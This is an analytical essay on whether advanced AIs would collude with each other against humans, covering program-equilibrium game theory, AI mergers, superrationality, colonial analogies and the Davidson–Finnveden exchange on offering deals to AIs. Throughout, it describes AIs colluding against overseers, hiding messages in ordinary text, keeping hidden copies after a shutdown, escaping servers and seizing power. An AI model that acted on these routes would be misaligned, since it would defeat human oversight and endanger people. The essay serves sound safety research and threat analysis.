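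The two sides are largely describing different periods. The symmetry objection applies while humans have enough power to be worth recruiting, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to superintelligences that no longer need them. He accepts that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asks what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering design, strategic planning and practice attacks on human defences. If that works, the early period is valuable even though it ends, because the defences will be in place before the stronger systems arrive.

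They also disagree about the burden of proof. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, and says that ruling out the whole approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky doesn't offer one, and he agrees that there must be some possible set of twenty superintelligences in which one betrays the rest. But developers can use only the AIs their training methods produce, and Drexler's claim doesn't establish whether those methods will produce a suitable set.

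### Humans in both camps

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AIs will have conflicts among themselves, just as humans do. He sees no particular reason to expect a war of AIs against humans rather than a war between groups of AIs with humans on both sides, and he doesn't assume that these groups will match today's alliances. He also doubts that different goals are the main cause of war. He thinks agents with conflicting values can live in peace under working institutions, and that war comes mostly from the breakdown of those institutions.

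One reply to Barnett is that although both sides would probably include humans and AIs, the AIs opposing a misaligned AI might also be misaligned, and might not much care which side won. For example, an AI might escape from OpenAI's servers and ally with North Korea, and the countries opposing it would use AIs too. Barnett would question calling the escaped AI "misaligned", since it could be perfectly aligned with North Korea. But it would still be misaligned in the sense used so far, because its developer did not want it to escape.

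In the example, H could be split into two human groups, H1 and H2, with 30 units each. H1 fights alongside A, and H2 alongside B. If A and B control the weapons their human partners depend on, the two AIs can stop fighting at any time and divide the humans' 60 units. A war between mixed camps can thus turn into an agreement between AIs without anyone planning it. Humans on each side are protected against this only if they can restrain or replace their own AI.

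Barnett's prediction about who would fight whom is plausible, because human groups have the same reason as Gelman's voters to form separate blocs. A country that broke with other humans to supply A with electricity could get a good price for it. But alliances between AIs and humans would not reliably protect humanity as a whole. If A and H1 win, H2 may lose all 30 of its units, and A will no longer need H1's help against B.

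### A coalition around partly aligned AIs

The critic who raised the symmetry objection also made a more hopeful proposal in the same 2022 debate. The critic thinks that if developers produced twenty advanced AIs, at least some would realistically care about humans to some degree. Those AIs could find each other, perhaps with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. An AI might use one to prove something about its goals without exposing its whole design. The partly aligned AIs would form a coalition, and the others would have to form a rival one.

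The first coalition might treat humans better than any of its members would alone. Suppose one AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them but increase it. They could naturally compromise by preserving humans and leaving that capacity unchanged. Their errors cancel out because they are opposed, and humans survive because both AIs want them to.

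The proposal compares the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and predicts that the unaligned AIs will turn on each other if they win. The comparison is shaky because the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, first made a pact with Germany and later did much of the fighting that defeated it. Another participant in the debate pointed out that democracies also cooperate with autocracies when it benefits them. Partly aligned AIs might likewise cooperate with AIs that don't care about humans at all, if caring a little about humans doesn't stop them from accepting a better offer.

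It could be almost certain that some AIs care about humans, yet unlikely that those AIs would prevail. Suppose there are twenty AIs of equal power, and each independently has a 25 percent chance of being partly aligned. It's then 99.7 percent likely that at least one is, so the proposal's premise is almost certainly true. But the chance that a majority (at least 11) are partly aligned is only 0.4 percent. If humans join them with as much power as four AIs, the coalition needs only nine AIs to have more power than the rest, and the chance of that is about 4 percent. If each AI's chance of being partly aligned were 50 percent, the chance of a majority without human help would be 41 percent. These probabilities are invented, and a minority could still win if its opponents were badly divided.

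Winning might not leave humans in charge either. One participant could imagine the scheme going to plan and the AIs still killing everyone and dividing the universe, though a small part of it would be something humans would have liked. The proposal's author replied that some plausible goals rule out killing humans, but didn't put much weight on humans staying in control and using the AIs as services. At best, then, H would probably benefit from the agreement without being a party to it.

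### AIs from similar training

These calculations depend on the AIs' goals varying independently, which is unlikely if the AIs have similar origins. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each have one to three leading AIs, running as a million copies. About ten minds would then make almost every decision. If most of an AI's goals come from its original training, and later instructions change them little, each company's copies would naturally form a faction.

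The companies' AIs could also end up resembling each other. Some researchers expect an AI that fails to learn the intended goal to learn a more or less random one, in which case two such AIs would rarely agree. Others expect training to favour goals that are simpler or faster to compute than the intended one and that work about as well during training. Such goals might look bizarre to humans but vary little between training runs, so if these researchers are right, A and B could have similar goals that are alien to H.

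Perfect similarity would change the odds for the partly aligned coalition as follows, with the same 25 percent chance as before.

| Among 20 AIs | Goals vary independently | All have the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| None is partly aligned | 0.3% | 75% |
| Between 1 and 10 are | 99.3% | 0% |
| At least 11 are | 0.4% | 25% |

Similarity among AI systems makes it far more likely that most of them are friendly to humans, but also far more likely that none are. A developer who believes its alignment method works might welcome this gamble, but for everyone else, variety protects better against the worst case.

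A and B can form a bloc without having identical goals. In the earlier model without binding agreements, B protected H because A would otherwise expel B next. Suppose instead that B values each unit in A's hands at a fraction *s* of a unit in its own. With H in the coalition, B has 39.2 units and A has 49, which is worth 39.2 + 49*s* to B. Letting A take everything is worth 100*s* to B. B prefers the second outcome once *s* is above about 0.77, so the prospect of being expelled by A no longer gives B a reason to protect H.

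Similar goals do not always lead to shared interests, though. If A and B both want theorems proved and don't mind who proves them, either can trust the other to use the electricity for that. If each wants to maximize its own power, their goals are similar but conflict directly. The symmetry critic regards the pursuit of power as the one goal that misaligned AIs are likely to converge on. If so, similar training would produce rivals. Which kind of goal present training methods favour is an empirical question. A bloc of AIs is much more likely if their goals concern the state of the world rather than their own position in it.

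### Colonial powers and their allies

People who expect an AI bloc often point to the European empires, which fought one another for centuries and still divided other continents between them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed that a power taking new coastline in Africa had to notify the others and maintain some authority there. Pairs of governments settled most of the borders in later treaties. By 1914 Europeans ruled nearly the whole continent, with Ethiopia and Liberia as the main exceptions. When the powers then went to war with each other, they also fought in Africa, using African soldiers and porters. The victors divided Germany's African colonies among themselves rather than returning the land to Africans.

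China in 1900 is a closer match for the shared-threat argument. The Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the support of the imperial court. Eight powers sent troops to relieve the legations, and in 1901 they imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver. The powers had conflicting aims in China, but the siege threatened people from all eight. By 1904 two members of the alliance, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other, mostly on Chinese soil. The Chinese side was also divided, as governors in the south-east ignored the court's declaration of war and made their own arrangements with the foreigners.

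Elsewhere the dividing line ran through both groups. The city-state of Tlaxcala first fought Hernán Cortés in 1519 and then joined him against its old enemy, the Aztec Empire. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of local allies. The Spaniards also fought each other. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an expedition to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and persuaded most of its men to join him. This fight between the stronger parties didn't help the Aztecs, because it left Cortés with a larger force.

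Tlaxcala got more for its help than most allies did. It kept its own local government, and the Spanish crown promised not to hand the city over to private lords. Some of its nobles could ride horses and carry arms. But it still owed tribute, epidemics killed much of its population, and its privileges eroded over the colonial period. Tlaxcala had become something between a party to the agreement and a beneficiary of it, since it could petition the crown to keep its promises but could no longer enforce them.

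Around 1750, Britain and France backed rival claimants to the throne of the Carnatic, in southern India. The British candidate, Muhammad Ali Khan, won, but after the French defeat he had no other power to turn to. He spent much of his reign in debt to British creditors, and the East India Company took over the government of his state in 1801, a few years after his death.

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, held a position between two empires for longer. From 1701 they were formally neutral between the French and the British, which gave both a reason to court them for about half a century. This ended when France was defeated. In 1763 France ceded its claims east of the Mississippi to Britain without consulting the Native nations that had fought for it. During the American Revolution most of the Haudenosaunee nations sided with Britain, while the Oneida mainly supported the Americans. Britain's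 peace treaty of 1783 made no provision for its Native allies. Although the Oneida had been on the winning side, they too lost almost all of their land over the following decades, most of it to New York State.

These cases support Barnett's view of who would fight whom, since outsiders recruited local allies almost everywhere. The outcomes for those allies are much less encouraging, because weaker allies had the most influence while two strong rivals needed them and usually lost it soon after one rival won or left. This fits the earlier finding that H's place depends on the balance between A and B. The Haudenosaunee had decades to use such a balance, but humans might have far less time if AIs improve quickly.

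The comparison with colonial conquest has limits. Disease did much of the damage in the Americas and has no obvious counterpart with AIs. People also tend to cite the episodes that suit them, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often strong rivals unite. The biggest difference is that humans build AIs, can still decide how many there will be, and can change or switch off the ones they have. Colonized peoples had no such control over the empires that arrived. This control gives humans more influence over AIs than Tlaxcala had over Spain, but it also makes humans a common threat to misaligned AIs.

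## Agreements that AIs could make and humans could not join

An AI that has nothing against humans may still turn down a generous offer from them if their promise is harder to check than another AI's. Suppose humans (H) offer an AI, B, 50 units for its help against another AI, A, while A offers B 40 units for its help against H. If B thinks H has a 70 percent chance of keeping its promise, H's offer is worth 35 units on average. If B can check that A will pay, A's offer is worth the full 40, so B sides with A.

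Much of the case for expecting AIs to make agreements without humans rests on the difficulty of making and checking commitments. To be full parties to a deal, humans have to be able to tell whether the others will keep their side, show that they will keep their own, and give up the option of changing their minds later. People use contracts, courts and reputations for this. AIs might have other methods that only work between AIs. Two AIs could then bind themselves to each other, and one would no longer need humans as protection against the other.

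### Reading each other's code

The prisoner's dilemma shows why promises are often worthless. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so both defect, even if they promised to cooperate, and each gets 1 instead of 3. For A and B, cooperating could mean sticking to a plan to divide H's property, and defecting could mean warning H in return for a reward, which H would want them to do.

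Now suppose each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other before choosing. A submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". If B submits the same text, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the outcome is stable. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for this kind of outcome in 2004. The players can cooperate even though they meet only once and have no court, because a player who switches to a program that defects causes the other player's program to defect too.

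This program, which later writers call CliqueBot, is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. AIs from different companies would be very unlikely to submit identical text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

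It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both could search in vain. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. It says that if a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
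2. If P were provable, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each would then cooperate, so P would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an equilibrium also requires that neither player can gain by switching to another program. This condition holds if the formal system proves only true statements, because FairBot then never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no switch can earn the 5. The two FairBots don't have to be copies, and can even use different programming languages or systems of logic.

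FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. The table shows what each program earns against four opponents.

| Program | Exact copy of itself | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
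|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A human has no program to submit. H may intend to keep its word, but FairBot will find no proof of this and will defect, just as it would against an enemy. Promising to cooperate no matter what wouldn't help, because PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators. H would have to prove both that it will cooperate with a reliable partner and that it won't cooperate with one that defects. It would also have to read A's program, which it can't do either.

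Yudkowsky and Soares make a less formal version of this argument on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It. They expect that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that turned out to be hard, the AIs could redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to read.

One objection is that current AIs are neural networks, not short programs. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and nobody can prove from those numbers how a network will act in a negotiation. Even ordinary code is hard to analyse if its author wants to mislead the reader. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analysis worked so badly that the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

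Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the names of the strategies hidden and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. These are good odds, but A might want better ones before relying on B for half of H's property.

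Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some agents were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's last one. In a simulation where the more successful types multiplied, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their score won. Readable code therefore didn't reliably lead to honest cooperation. The agents also read only short programs that other agents had written, which is much easier than reading the agents themselves. Every game had two players, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave games where two agents pair up against a third to future work, so their results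 don't show whether reading code would help A and B combine against H.

A second objection is that A could show B a trustworthy program and then run a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both players can always switch programs undetected, reading programs makes no difference to the stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect again. B could test how A behaves, but this doesn't help if A can tell a test from the real game.

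However, A and B may not need to understand each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight small programs and varied their transparency, meaning how much each could learn about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which program it is). They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. Only programs that had to be certain needed full transparency. When programs had to be 80 percent sure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. When 50 percent was enough, the threshold was 0.14 for one kind of information and 0.07 for another.

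The exact thresholds are specific to those eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between such toy programs and neural networks. They treat cooperation in the model as collusion against a human overseer, and conclude that designers should pay attention to what AIs can learn about each other. The simulations make the first objection less reassuring because they suggest that partial insight into each other may be enough for AIs to collude.

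### A merged successor

A and B could also avoid having to trust each other by combining into one AI. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in *trade or merge?* (2008), which compares AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of those costs but makes it harder to keep everyone in the company working towards the same end. AIs might find merging more attractive because they could build a third AI to pursue both their goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number that reflects how much an agent wants it.

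The main benefit is that A and B don't have to fight. Suppose both want all 100 units, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would destroy 30 percent of the prize. The winner would get 70 units, so A can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting and B 0.4 × 70 = 28. If they instead merge and give each side's goals a share equal to its chance of winning, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from 42 to 72 units for A, with the rest going to B.

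A treaty could divide the units the same way, but A might later grow stronger and break it. After a merger, A no longer exists as a separate agent, so it can't break the agreement. The agreement lasts as long as the successor keeps the goals its builders gave it.

The successor's mixture of goals also has to produce the division that A and B agreed on. Suppose A and B each want as many units as possible for their own purposes, and the successor maximizes 0.6 times A's units plus 0.4 times B's units. Each unit then counts for more if it goes to A, so the successor gives A all 100. A and B could fix this by writing the 60–40 division into the design. The same weights would also produce that division if each side's utility were the logarithm of its units, because each extra unit would then add less utility. If A and B offered to give human welfare a weight of 0.2, H might expect 20 units and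 get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans wouldn't be able to tell the designs that cheat them from the ones that don't, and H could make this mistake even with a design that has only three weights.

The AIs also have to roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. If A puts its own chance at 80 percent and B puts its own at 65 percent, A will want at least 56 units and B at least 45.5. That totals 101.5, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. AIs that can inspect each other's forces might disagree less about the odds than governments do, although revealing a weapon can make it easier to defeat.

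The AIs would also need a safe way to build the successor. In one online discussion of merging, a sceptic argued that an AI clever enough to prove its own honesty would also be clever enough to fake the proof. Another participant replied that the AIs wouldn't need to prove anything about themselves. They could agree on a design, build the new AI where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources and then shut down. This is a good answer because each AI only has to check the successor. The shutdown is probably the weakest step, since either AI could keep a hidden copy of itself.

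Neural networks may not have separate utility functions that could be combined. Dai suggests that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and have a shared successor maximize a weighted average of the outputs. If only some AIs could do this, he would expect them to win out over the others because they could cooperate better. Nobody has shown that networks have such parts. One of Dai's critics also pointed out that current AIs cannot merge at all and that the ability to coordinate would probably grow gradually, which would give humans some warning.

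Human control could also prevent a merger. Dai notes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or correct it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, since the successor can't both accept and refuse correction. He sees this as a competitive disadvantage for controllable AIs. It also protects H, as long as A and B are both under human control.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings, one of which includes a merger between AIs. By 2029, the United States and China both have large arsenals of AI-designed weapons, and the leading AI on each side is secretly misaligned. The AIs help the two governments negotiate a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to look after both nations, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs instead. The two AIs don't trust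 each other to keep a bargain, but each can watch the replacement take place. In 2030, when humans have become an obstacle, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The governments signed the treaty but were not parties to the real agreement between the AIs, because they couldn't tell what goals Consensus-1 had.

In a response to the scenario, Gatlen finds this cooperation implausible because the two AIs have very unequal power and negotiation between them would involve a lot of friction. Unequal power doesn't rule out a deal by itself. If A had a 95 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 units and war destroyed 30 percent of it, fighting would give A 66.5 and B 3.5 on average, while merging would give them 95 and 5. But a very one-sided war might destroy only 2 percent. Fighting would then give them 93.1 and 4.9, so merging would save only 2 units in total. Designing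 and checking a joint successor could easily use up more than that, so Gatlen's two objections are stronger together than separately.

An AI that enforces a deal between other AIs doesn't have to leave humans out. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario with several closely matched companies, also has an enforcer called Consensus-1. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, this enforcer limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources of space and another to 50 percent, and human institutions such as markets distribute the rest. Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, thought the scenario was too optimistic in having an AI enforce a treaty that humans designed and in assuming that humans would stay in charge. Humans' position in such a deal depends heavily on whether they can check the enforcer before handing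 over power and whether they can still refuse.

### Predicting each other by similar reasoning

Some people think A and B could cooperate even if they couldn't communicate or read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues trace this idea to an argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two perfectly rational players in the same situation should make the same choice, just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will then get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they don't, so both should cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

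The players don't have to be exactly alike. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. A can expect 3*q* if it cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* if it defects, so cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. But many decision theorists would reject this calculation. They argue that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A should treat B's choice as fixed, and defecting then always scores higher. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, to say the least, that knowing the other player has similar abilities is enough for cooperation.

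In *A Common-Sense Case*, Thane Ruthenis argues that the idea would work for superintelligences. For any situation and set of goals, he says, some action is best, and better reasoners will use increasingly similar methods to find it. Each AI could then work out what the others will do by looking at its own reasoning, and they could form a conspiracy without exchanging messages. He compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two know each other well enough to invent the same alibi. The third doesn't know them, so his story doesn't match and he looks guilty, even though the other two had no wish to harm him.

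*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Nate Soares, 2022) argues that even if this kind of reasoning leads AIs to cooperate with each other, we should not expect it to make them cooperate with humans. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take just the first of two boxes or take both. The second box contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million, but only if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the second box behind. An agent that considers how others predict its behavior will take only the first box, because agents of that kind find the $1 million inside. But if someone fills both boxes regardless of the prediction, the same agent takes both. It leaves the second box behind only when the contents of the first depend on whether it would do so.

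Soares applies the same reasoning to an AI that humans have built. If humans could recognize in advance which AIs would later share with them, and refused to build any others, an AI would have a reason to be one that shares. But humans who can't tell the difference will build the AI either way, so it gains nothing by sharing. PrudentBot exploits a program that always cooperates for the same reason: the program will cooperate whatever PrudentBot does. A and B might predict each other well enough for each one's choice to depend on the other's, but H's choice would not depend on theirs in the same way.

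This is a strong argument against expecting good treatment from an AI just because it has a sophisticated decision theory. The argument is weaker if H deals with the AIs many times, because H can respond to what A did in the past even if it can't predict what A will do next.

The claim that A and B would predict each other is doubtful. Perfect reasoners might agree on every fact and still disagree about how to divide the gains. In the war example, both do better than fighting if A gets between 42 and 72 units. A would like to hold out for 72, and B would like to hold A down to 42. They can't settle on a division by logic alone, and they'll fight if neither gives way. A and B also don't run the same computation, since they have different goals and different amounts of power. The argument fits copies of one AI much better, because copies do run the same computation.

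### Faster and richer negotiation

Ruthenis considers code-reading and similar reasoning plausible but unnecessary. He relies mainly on his earlier argument that the strong talk to each other more than to the weak. In his story about the tribe and the two industrial nations, the tribe makes one nation a good offer, which it seriously considers. But the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next audience. The nation with the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another dispute. This makes its rival suspicious and the planned trap harder to set, so the offer is worth less. The rival then makes a better offer, and the tribe isn't there to respond.

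A nation also has to weigh the offer against everything else it wants from its rival. It might gain from betraying the rival over the tribe's land but lose a trade agreement as a result. Similarly, B might refuse a good offer from H for help against A because accepting could endanger its many other deals with A.

Timing matters a lot in a contest like the earlier one over 100 units, where no division was stable. If human governments needed a week to approve each offer and the AIs exchanged one proposal per second, A and B would exchange 604,800 proposals between two of H's offers. They could finish bargaining while H was still discussing its reply. Ruthenis adds that AIs could hide messages in ordinary text or code, so H might not know that they were negotiating.

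Fast communication helps A and B find a deal they both like, but each still needs a reason to believe the other will keep it. Ruthenis's industrial nations have armies and long-standing relations that give them some reason to trust each other's agreements. A and B would need something similar, such as code-reading, a merger or a way to punish betrayal. His argument therefore depends more on the other mechanisms than it first appears to.

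Humans may also be able to limit how much the AIs talk to each other. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* describes a common way for companies to run software, in which a program answers a short request and then forgets it. An AI that worked like this might assess a hospital patient and then, milliseconds later, a building's stability, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have little opportunity to bargain with other AIs. This would be a real safeguard, but it would make the AI less useful commercially, because long projects benefit from an AI that has a memory and can work with other AIs.

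### An AI that signs for humans

H could try to overcome these disadvantages by sending its own AI to negotiate. This delegate could read A's code, let A read its code, and reply as quickly as A does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider a similar role for agents that represent a particular person or organization, for example by negotiating a company's supply contracts. They argue that such an agent shouldn't simply be generous, because it has to protect the interests of whoever it represents.

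H would then have to know that the delegate is loyal. In *AI 2027*, each government relies on its own AI, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Ruthenis raises the same dilemma that Yudkowsky raised about setting AIs against each other: if humans could verify an AI's loyalty, they wouldn't need the scheme, and if they can't, they don't know whom the delegate is working for.

This overlooks delegates that are much simpler than A and B. H could make a single promise believable without an AI that has all of its values. For example, it could use a short program that supplies electricity to A and B each day only if meters show that human cities are still receiving theirs. Both human engineers and A could check this program. H could then submit it, and the AIs could read how its behaviour depends on what they do.

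H must be unable to override the program, or A will see it as just another promise. A and B must also be unable to seize the power station or build their own. The program can only enforce terms that instruments can measure, so it could protect the supply of electricity more easily than political freedom. H could add legal promises, but they would only help if the AIs had some reason to rely on human courts.

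Glass tested a form of mutual inspection that humans could take part in. Each player writes a plain-language document about when it would share. In each encounter, one player holds 60 units, and a language model reads both players' documents to work out whether the holder's document requires splitting the units equally or keeping them all. In a tournament of nine strategies, the best one shared only with players who would share with it. Always keeping the units came last, and always sharing came second to last. When Glass repeated the tournament's 81 decisions with two other models, they agreed with the first model on 79 and 78.

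This suggests that parties can judge each other's intentions fairly consistently without a mathematical proof. However, the language model both interpreted the documents and carried them out, so no player could write one thing and do another. Every player also took turns holding the 60 units. If only A and B ever hold the units, they don't need to care what H writes.

The tournament also shows how unconditional goodwill might fare. One successful strategy took from players who always shared, because their generosity helped the takers survive. Another punished anyone who would rob a player who always shared. Glass simulated the spread of successful strategies from 2,000 different starting mixtures. In about 80 percent of cases, the players who always shared nearly died out. They survived in the other 20 percent, where enough players had started with the strategy that protected them.

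## Whether humans could outbid other AIs as partners

Even if AIs can bind themselves to each other more easily than to humans, humans might still win one of them over with a better offer. The researcher Tom Davidson raised this possibility in July 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He asked why several misaligned AIs that could overthrow humanity together would collude with each other "rather than with some human group."

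The discussion was about the scenario *AI 2027*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had argued that people could defend themselves against AIs much better than *AI 2027* assumed. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, added that a government could try to protect itself by using military AIs from several companies. But he thought all of them might be misaligned, and might then overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson's question was a reply to Finnveden.

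### The exchange between Davidson and Finnveden

Davidson's main point was that humans need only one defector, because a single misaligned faction that sided with them could inform on all the others. Humans can also make their offers openly, while AIs that plot against them have to make theirs in secret.

Finnveden favoured offering deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than humans, used everywhere and intent on gaining resources. He expected such AIs to find a way to communicate. He also thought humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large percentage of all future resources, and would lose a great deal if they did. If the AIs were capable enough, humans probably couldn't judge which faction was telling the truth about the others, or which technical plan would leave humans in charge.

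Davidson replied that good communication would at best make AIs as able to deal with each other as with humans. He thought humans had the advantage in trust, because they can back their promises with courts and other institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs that plan to seize power are breaking the law and lying, which gives each of them a reason to doubt the others. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other because they have undermined the rule of law. But revolutionaries tend to fall out after they have won, so this helps H only if A and B foresee the conflict and therefore never try to seize power.

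Finnveden put the chance that humans would make a large enough offer below 50 percent, even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. He considered that AIs might bungle their deals too, but expected developers to keep making AIs smarter until they no longer did so. He also didn't think the AIs would rely on promises, because they could arrange for each of them to keep bargaining power after the takeover. For example, one AI might control the chip factories and another the power stations, so that neither could do without the other.

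Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make such deals, and that humans might not be. But he pointed out that a few people could make a payment without the consent of all humanity, and that humans could also set up mutual leverage with an AI and use the courts. Finnveden answered that a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that nobody would later reverse, or weapons to enforce payment, so serious leverage would probably need a government's help. An AI with modest wants might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet.

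Finnveden and Davidson didn't resolve whether humans could tell which AI to believe. Finnveden worried about facts that humans can't check and false arguments too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. Davidson thought some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's servers. AIs might choose a plot that an informer couldn't explain to humans, but Davidson noted that this would limit which plots they could use.

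Another participant, GideonF, suggested that humans might offer one AI 80 percent of the future for helping them defeat two others, when a takeover shared among the three AIs would give it only a third. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, the AI would do better by siding with humans as long as it thought they were at least 42 percent likely to keep their promise. Finnveden agreed that the AIs were not certain to collude, but again doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

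### How an AI values a larger share

Much of this disagreement depends on how much an AI gains from additional resources. An AI has diminishing returns to resources if each extra unit does less for its goal than the one before, and linear returns if every unit does the same amount. An AI whose goal is to keep one data centre running has sharply diminishing returns, while one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might have linear returns.

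Suppose humans offer an AI a guaranteed 1 percent of all future resources. If the AI refuses, it can join a takeover that has a 20 percent chance of giving it half of everything. If the AI values resources linearly, the offer is worth 0.01 and the takeover is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the AI refuses.

If the AI's utility is the square root of its share, the offer is worth √0.01 = 0.10 and the takeover is worth 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14. The AI still refuses the offer, even with diminishing returns.

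The result changes if utility is the logarithm of the AI's share. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the calculation assumes that the AI keeps a small share, here one millionth of everything, if the takeover fails. Using logarithms to base 10, the offer of 1 percent is worth −2. The takeover is worth 0.2 × log(0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.000001), or about −4.9, so the AI accepts the offer. It would also accept if failure left it with any other share below about 0.4 percent.

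The table shows the smallest offer that would win over each kind of AI, depending on how likely it thinks H is to deliver. If H doesn't deliver, the AI ends up with the same millionth.

| Form of the AI's utility | H certain to pay | H 50% likely to pay | H 25% likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Square root | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Logarithm | 0.0014% | 0.019% | 3.6% |

When the AI fully trusts H, H has to offer a linear AI about 7,000 times as much as a logarithmic one. When the AI thinks H is only 25 percent likely to keep its promise, H has to offer the linear AI only about 11 times as much. The difference shrinks because an AI with strongly diminishing returns dislikes gambling, and a doubtful promise is a gamble, as a takeover is. If the AI thinks H is only 20 percent likely to keep its promise, which is also the takeover's chance of success, H has to offer half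 of everything in all three cases. Davidson is therefore right that some AIs could be satisfied with little, but only if they trust humans.

Finnveden works through similar cases in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. Using an estimate that the universe could support 10⁵⁴ human lives, he imagines a billion AIs dividing a millionth of it equally, which gives each enough for 10³⁹ lives. Dividing a tenth of the universe would give each enough for 10⁴⁴. If an AI's utility is zero with enough for one life and rises by one with each tenfold increase, the small share adds 39 and moving to the large one adds only 5 more, so the AI would mostly care about getting the small share.

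He also points out that promises may make little difference to AIs like this. If AIs helped humans stay in control, at least one person in a thousand would probably want to give them at least a thousandth of that person's resources, even without a promise. He thinks a strong promise might raise an AI's chance of getting the millionth of resources it wants by about 10 percentage points. So explicit offers may matter least to the AIs that would accept the smallest share.

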